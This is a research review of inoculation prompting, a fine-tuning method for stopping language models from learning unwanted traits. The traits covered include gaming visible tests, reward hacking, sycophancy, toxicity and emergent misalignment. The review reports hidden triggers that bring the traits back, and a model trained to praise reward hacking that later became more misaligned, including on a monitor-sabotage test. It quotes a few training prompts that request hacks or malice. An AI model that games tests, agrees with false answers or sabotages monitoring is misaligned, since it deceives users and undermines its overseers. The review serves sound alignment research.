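| Programming in Python | Gaming the visible test | Qwen 2 7B base, Mixtral Instruct | "Your code should only work on the provided test case…" |
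| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings when a review mentions ambience | Llama 3 8B Instruct | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Toxicity | Qwen 2 7B base | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" |

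For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models in the ordinary way and added a safety instruction, such as a request for a general solution, only when testing them.

In the programming experiment, every training solution for Qwen was a hack. All four inoculation prompts did better than the safety instruction, and surprisingly, two of them left the model writing more correct programs than before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned from the hacks to follow instructions and write proper code without adopting the hacking. When half the solutions were correct, all the inoculation prompts they tried improved on the original model. Mixtral improved only slightly when trained only on hacks.

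In the restaurant data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambience would do badly. Training on the flawed data lowered accuracy, and the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the loss. Prompts that gave food or shoe size as the reason for high ratings did much worse.

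The sycophancy experiment showed how much the wording matters. In training, the user always proposed a correct answer, and the model praised the user and confirmed it. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to accept wrong answers later, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" worked far less well. Most of the successful prompts slightly reduced accuracy on the maths task. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce the more important problem, agreement with wrong answers, because they had not requested it.

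The training data for toxicity were 24,000 posts from a Reddit debating forum, each with a reply that was both persuasive and abusive. Four of the five inoculation prompts produced less harassment than the safety instruction, and the replies also became slightly more persuasive. The prompt that failed was a request for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", which gives little guidance on how to write one.

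These experiments give good evidence that the method can help a model learn a skill without also learning a flaw, although Wichers and colleagues deliberately made the flaws common and easy to describe. Neither they nor Tan and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

### Choosing a prompt

If a prompt works by making the trait likely before fine-tuning, developers can compare prompts without fine-tuning a model for each one. Wichers and colleagues propose trying each candidate on the original model and choosing the one that brings out the most unwanted behaviour. To test this, they correlated how strongly each prompt brought out the behaviour with how well it later worked as an inoculation prompt. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxicity, 0.57 for sycophancy and 0.57 for reward hacking in Mixtral.

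Each of these figures comes from only 9 to 21 prompts, some of them neutral or irrelevant. Part of the correlation therefore reflects the easy distinction between prompts that mention the trait and prompts that do not, and the rule may be less helpful to a developer choosing among several relevant prompts. In the sycophancy experiment, prompts that brought out no extra sycophancy never worked, but three that brought out a lot also worked poorly, so the rule seems better at rejecting bad prompts than at finding the best one.

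The rule failed completely for Qwen 2 base, a model without prior training in following instructions. None of the inoculation prompts made the original model game tests, yet some worked well. This also poses a problem for the explanation behind the rule. The model may have learned to follow instructions early in fine-tuning, so that the prompt began to account for the hacks during training. A prompt can also raise the probability of a hack from one in a million to one in a thousand without producing any hacks in a modest sample. Neither possibility would explain a result with Mixtral, which does follow instructions. An example of a hacked solution worked well as an inoculation prompt for Mixtral, although it produced no hacking before training.

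Models that refuse harmful requests pose a similar problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in experiments on emergent misalignment, inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the original model rejected them. The best of ten rewordings was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

### Origins of the method and the name

The idea goes back to a control condition in Jan Betley and colleagues' early 2025 paper, which introduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code that the user had not asked for became broadly misaligned. The "educational" dataset contained the same code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security, and models trained on this version did not show broad misalignment (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues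 suggested that the request made it possible to explain the code without assuming malicious intent.

Tan and colleagues regard this as an early case of inoculation, although the educational requests varied between examples and an inoculation prompt is usually fixed. They found that the educational models still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, just as their own inoculated models did. However, the educational training may itself have caused some misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that a later study of openly available models found more misalignment after this training than in the original model.

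In July 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues described preventative steering, which changes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of its prompts. They computed a model's average activations when it showed a trait and when it showed the opposite, and called the difference between the two averages a "persona vector". During fine-tuning they added this vector *v*, scaled by a strength *ε*, to the activations *h* at one layer, giving *h* + *εv*. They stopped adding it after fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues call this a variant of inoculation prompting.

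Grant and colleagues found that steering and inoculation prompting can protect a model about equally well but seem to work differently. After training on the malicious answers, a model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil without protection, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompts. But steering at this strength raised the loss from 3.70 to 3.97 nats, so it cannot have worked by making the answers easier to predict. Grant and colleagues suggest that the steering vector adds more of the trait than is needed to fit the data, and training then pushes the model away from the trait. This would also explain why steering could remove a trait that a model already had. When they continued training an already malicious model on malicious answers, steering left its score 61 points lower than ordinary training did, and inoculation prompting less than one point lower. The inoculation figures come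 from training with three alternating prompts. With a single fixed prompt, as in the original papers, inoculation also reduced an existing trait, but by much less than steering did.

Steering can also change behaviour it does not target. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied steering while fine-tuning three models on made-up facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61% to 22%, while the tendency to make things up stayed at almost 95%. The fall may have occurred because the fine-tuning data had weakened the model's refusals and steering counteracted this.

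The two groups that published *Inoculation Prompting* papers in October 2025 had been working on the same idea separately. When Wichers and colleagues discovered this, Daniel Tan suggested the name, and the papers were released on the same day with a joint announcement. In their subtitle, Tan and colleagues originally claimed that eliciting traits during training "can suppress them at test-time", but for the ICLR machine-learning conference they changed this to the more cautious "can reduce trait expression at test-time". Neither paper cites McGuire.

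## What inoculation prompting leaves in the model, and how the method has been revised

An inoculated model has often learned the unwanted trait but shows it only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues could bring these traits back fairly easily by changing the system prompt. Their models fine-tuned on insecure code behaved well under ordinary prompts, but gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the system prompt was "You write secure code", the opposite of what the training data showed.

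Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same code with the same inoculation prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and found triggers unrelated to programming, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These triggers had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version fine-tuned on secure code, so they came from the inoculated training.

In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation made the trait stronger than before in one context. The training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all to questions with the same unusual formatting instruction. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to questions in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them rarely or never called themselves Hitler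 without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when given the inoculation prompt. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of these models and produced the Hitler persona 90% of the time in others, although the models differed only in the random seed used for training. When the researchers instead trained with an inoculation prompt about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

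Other remedies for emergent misalignment have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when it was asked to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% of them were misaligned. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions would miss the problem whichever remedy they used.

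Inoculation may also make a model more likely to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of the six models they tested. One was Qwen 2.5 7B base, which gamed tests more often when told to and complied more with unrelated harmful requests. The other was the model that rated restaurant reviews. In the other four, inoculation made no clear difference or reduced compliance. The model trained on abusive Reddit replies, for example, was less abusive when asked to be mean. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples of refusals to the training data. In preliminary experiments, they found that protection against toxicity and reward hacking may weaken with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually stops treating the inoculation prompt as an instruction.

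### Conditionalization

Conditionalization means that a model learns to show a trait only when features of the training prompt are present. This makes inoculation experiments hard to interpret. The researcher trains with one prompt and tests with another, so a trait may seem to disappear only because the prompt has changed. *Inoculation Adapters* cites evidence that any fixed training prompt can have this effect, whatever it describes, and can suppress wanted traits too.

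The experiments behind this claim covered seven set-ups, most based on those of Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues. In five, irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about Venus, weakened some of the traits. Inoculation prompts usually weakened the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Even replacing one neutral system prompt with another between training and testing noticeably reduced emergent misalignment. But the size of the effect varies widely. It was absent from the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, and random sentences gave almost no protection in the experiment by Grant and colleagues.

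One way to measure conditionalization is to train with thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so that the model has no fixed sentence to tie the traits to. When the training answers were both French and playful, a single prompt requesting playfulness suppressed both traits. Using many rewordings restored most of the French and only a little of the playfulness. In most other set-ups, rewording also weakened the suppression of the unwanted trait. With insecure code and with examples of reward hacking, it removed most or all of the protection against emergent misalignment.

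These results do not prove that the original protection was only conditionalization. Varied wording may also make it harder for the model to learn that the prompt accounts for the bad behaviour, which is what inoculation is supposed to rely on, and each result came from a single training run. The experiments do show that a researcher needs to run at least an irrelevant-prompt control, and to measure the wanted trait, before attributing a drop in the unwanted trait to the prompt's meaning.

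### Predicting which prompts bring the trait back

If a prompt about secure code can bring back misalignment, similar wording is a poor guide to which prompts are dangerous. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) measured similarity in the models' hidden states instead. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored. Other prompts produced rates in between.

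For each test prompt *t*, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state *h*(*q*, *t*), a vector of activations at the last piece of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer question *q*. They then calculated

*a*(*t*) = average over *q* of cos(*h*(*q*, *t*), *μ*),

where *μ* is the average hidden state across the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A high score means that the test prompt puts the model into much the same state as the training prompts did. For comparison, they used a separate language model to measure how similar each test prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt. They also repeated the experiment with models inoculated against writing in capitals. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how often the trait came back:

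| Trait | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably fails for capitals because an instruction never to use them resembles an instruction always to use them. Hidden states could help developers screen a long list of prompts for likely triggers, although someone still has to think of the prompts. The correlations do not show that similar hidden states cause the trait to return, and Kwon and colleagues tested only one family of models.

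### Less agreement without more correction

Sycophancy poses a different problem, since developers want a model to give the right answer as well as stop agreeing with a false one. Wichers and colleagues measured the model's agreement with wrong answers and its accuracy when the user proposed no answer, but neither measure shows whether the model corrects a mistaken user.

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports a stricter version of this test, with 16 inoculation prompts placed either before or after the user's message. Placing them after the message worked better, reducing agreement with false answers by 20.9 percentage points on average and by 55.3 points with the best prompt. But in every condition, fewer than 0.6% of responses genuinely corrected the user. The models instead refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false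 answer or reasoning. How strongly a prompt brought out sycophancy before training only weakly predicted how well it worked.

This result weakens one of the four successes that Wichers and colleagues reported. One might expect it, since their training data contained no corrections and an inoculation prompt cannot supply a skill that is missing from the examples.

### Inoculating only some of the examples

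The simplest revision adds the inoculation prompt only to training examples that show the unwanted trait. The other examples keep an ordinary prompt, so they train the wanted behaviour in the kind of context where people will use the model. In a small experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, every training answer was in capitals, which was the wanted trait, and half were also malicious. Inoculating only the malicious half suppressed the malice and preserved more of the capitals than inoculating every example. When the wanted trait was citing sources, it made little difference whether half or all of the examples were inoculated.

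*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into stratified inoculation prompting, which is meant for datasets in which most examples combine a wanted and an unwanted trait, so that discarding the bad ones would leave too little to train on. The developer selects a small set of examples that are almost certainly clean and gives them a variety of prompts that do not request the unwanted trait. Some of these prompts are neutral, some are unrelated statements, and some forbid the trait. All the other examples get the inoculation prompt. The clean examples are also repeated more often in training. In the main experiments they made up 5% of the dataset but 25% of the examples drawn during training.

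Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared this stratified method with ordinary inoculation in six set-ups, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One set-up combined French with capital letters, and another combined historical background with dangerous advice about extreme sports. In all six, the stratified method left less of the unwanted trait under every kind of prompt that did not request it. On average, it also preserved more of the wanted trait. In all three set-ups with harmful advice, it reduced emergent misalignment more than ordinary inoculation did.

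Part of the improvement came from repeating clean examples, since ordinary inoculation also improved when Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the same examples equally often. The stratified method still did better, so the varied prompts matter as well. When the data was sorted, treating bad examples as clean brought back much more of the unwanted trait, while the opposite mistake did little harm. It is therefore safer to inoculate an example when a developer is unsure about it.

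With the stratified method, a user can still elicit the trait by requesting it directly. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that replacing half the bad answers paired with the inoculation prompt with clean ones roughly halved the trait's expression under that prompt. They also added a clause to the prompt saying that the trait appears only with a certain password. The trait then appeared mostly when the prompt and the correct password were both present, and a developer could delete the password from users' messages before the model received them.

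### Replacing the prompt

An inoculation adapter is a small set of add-on weights used in place of the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* describes three steps. The developer first trains an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, which can come from an unrelated dataset. With this adapter attached and its weights frozen, the developer trains a second adapter on the real data, which contain both the wanted and unwanted traits. The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. Finally, the developer discards the frozen adapter and keeps the second.

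Using an adapter removes the need for a prompt that can bring out the trait. In one test, the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the original model could not produce on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapter, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though its training data contained no unencoded French. Adapters also suppressed hate speech, which the original model refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions poorly.

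Adapters also left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. In three set-ups, models trained with inoculation prompting showed the unwanted trait when a test prompt negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. The basic adapter created no such triggers, and an automated search for others found none beyond any already present in the original model. A random adapter gave no protection, so the adapter's frozen weights have to encode the trait.

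However, the basic adapter also preserves less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting does. Two variants that learn when to reduce the adapter's influence preserve more of the wanted trait, but they suppress the unwanted trait less and leave more triggers. Averaged over nine set-ups, the adapters offered the best available compromises, but wide confidence intervals leave the size of their advantage uncertain.

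In a separate comparison, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested the ordinary, reworded, adapter and stratified methods on three models of about 30 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports, with historical background as the wanted trait. The stratified method left the least reckless advice and preserved the most history. The adapter weakened the inoculation prompt as a trigger in two models, but erased the wanted trait. In the stratified models, the prompt still worked as a trigger when a user typed it.

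Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English prompt with an invented word. They added an entry to the model's vocabulary, trained only that entry to stand for the trait, and used it as the inoculation prompt in a version of the stratified method. They deleted the entry before release so that no user could type it. In Qwen, the English prompt then produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% after the stratified method. But the trait was still in the model. A computer search for triggers that used the model's weights recovered much of the trait in Gemma, some in OLMo and none in Qwen. The invented word also did not work for sycophancy or harassment.

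### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training responses, so an inoculation prompt affects what the model tries as well as what it learns. A prompt that permits reward hacking may lead the model to hack sooner and more often.

The method nevertheless seems to have worked at Anthropic. *Inoculation Adapters* cites a 2025 report by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues there that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in the company's own training environments. Africa and Holmes cite later Anthropic reports that describe its use in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

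Dubiński and colleagues tested whether training on a model's own responses would avoid the hidden triggers. They had GPT-4.1 give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same prompt. With the prompt restored at test time, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. The same method helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

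Recontextualization, which Ariana Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses the prompt's effect on the answers the model generates. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model generates answers under a prompt *x*⁻ that discourages misbehaviour, and then trains on them under a prompt *x*⁺ that permits it. The developer samples *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*⁻) but adjusts log *p*(*y* | *x*⁺). The discouraging prompt should keep hacks rare, and the permissive one should account for those that still occur.

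Ordinary inoculation can also make a model learn the real task more slowly. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles with an automatic test they could cheat. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 solutions, of which 1.2% were hacks. Reinforcement learning then raised its hacking rate to 96%. Inoculation prompting kept the rate below 20%, but the share of puzzles the model really solved dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Penalising detected hacks preserved performance better. Removing the hacks before fine-tuning worked best, and the model then almost never hacked and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

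These alternatives depend on developers being able to recognise a hack, which is easy in an arithmetic puzzle. Inoculation is most useful where developers cannot recognise hacks reliably, and the experiment provides little evidence about those cases. Khalifa and colleagues also compared the remedies on only one model.

Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's results on open models have had conflicting outcomes. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 7 to 120 billion parameters to hack rewards. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that the models consistently learned to hack but only sometimes became misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit. This may have more to do with the models than the method, since a benefit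 is hard to detect when there is little misalignment to prevent.

Jose and Stastny did find a benefit from inoculation in their own experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned. Those trained with a prompt that described hacking as acceptable also hacked, but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny mainly asked whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance against later training that the developer does not control. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The training seemed to instill this view, since the model's outputs praised reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of the model's own hacks. But after reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt,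 the model was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

The documents had already caused some misalignment before reinforcement learning began, mainly in one test about sabotaging a monitoring system. The difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out (p = .016). In another experiment they used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, and models that later learned to hack adopted those opinions. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character. A prompt present during training did override that link in the same environment.
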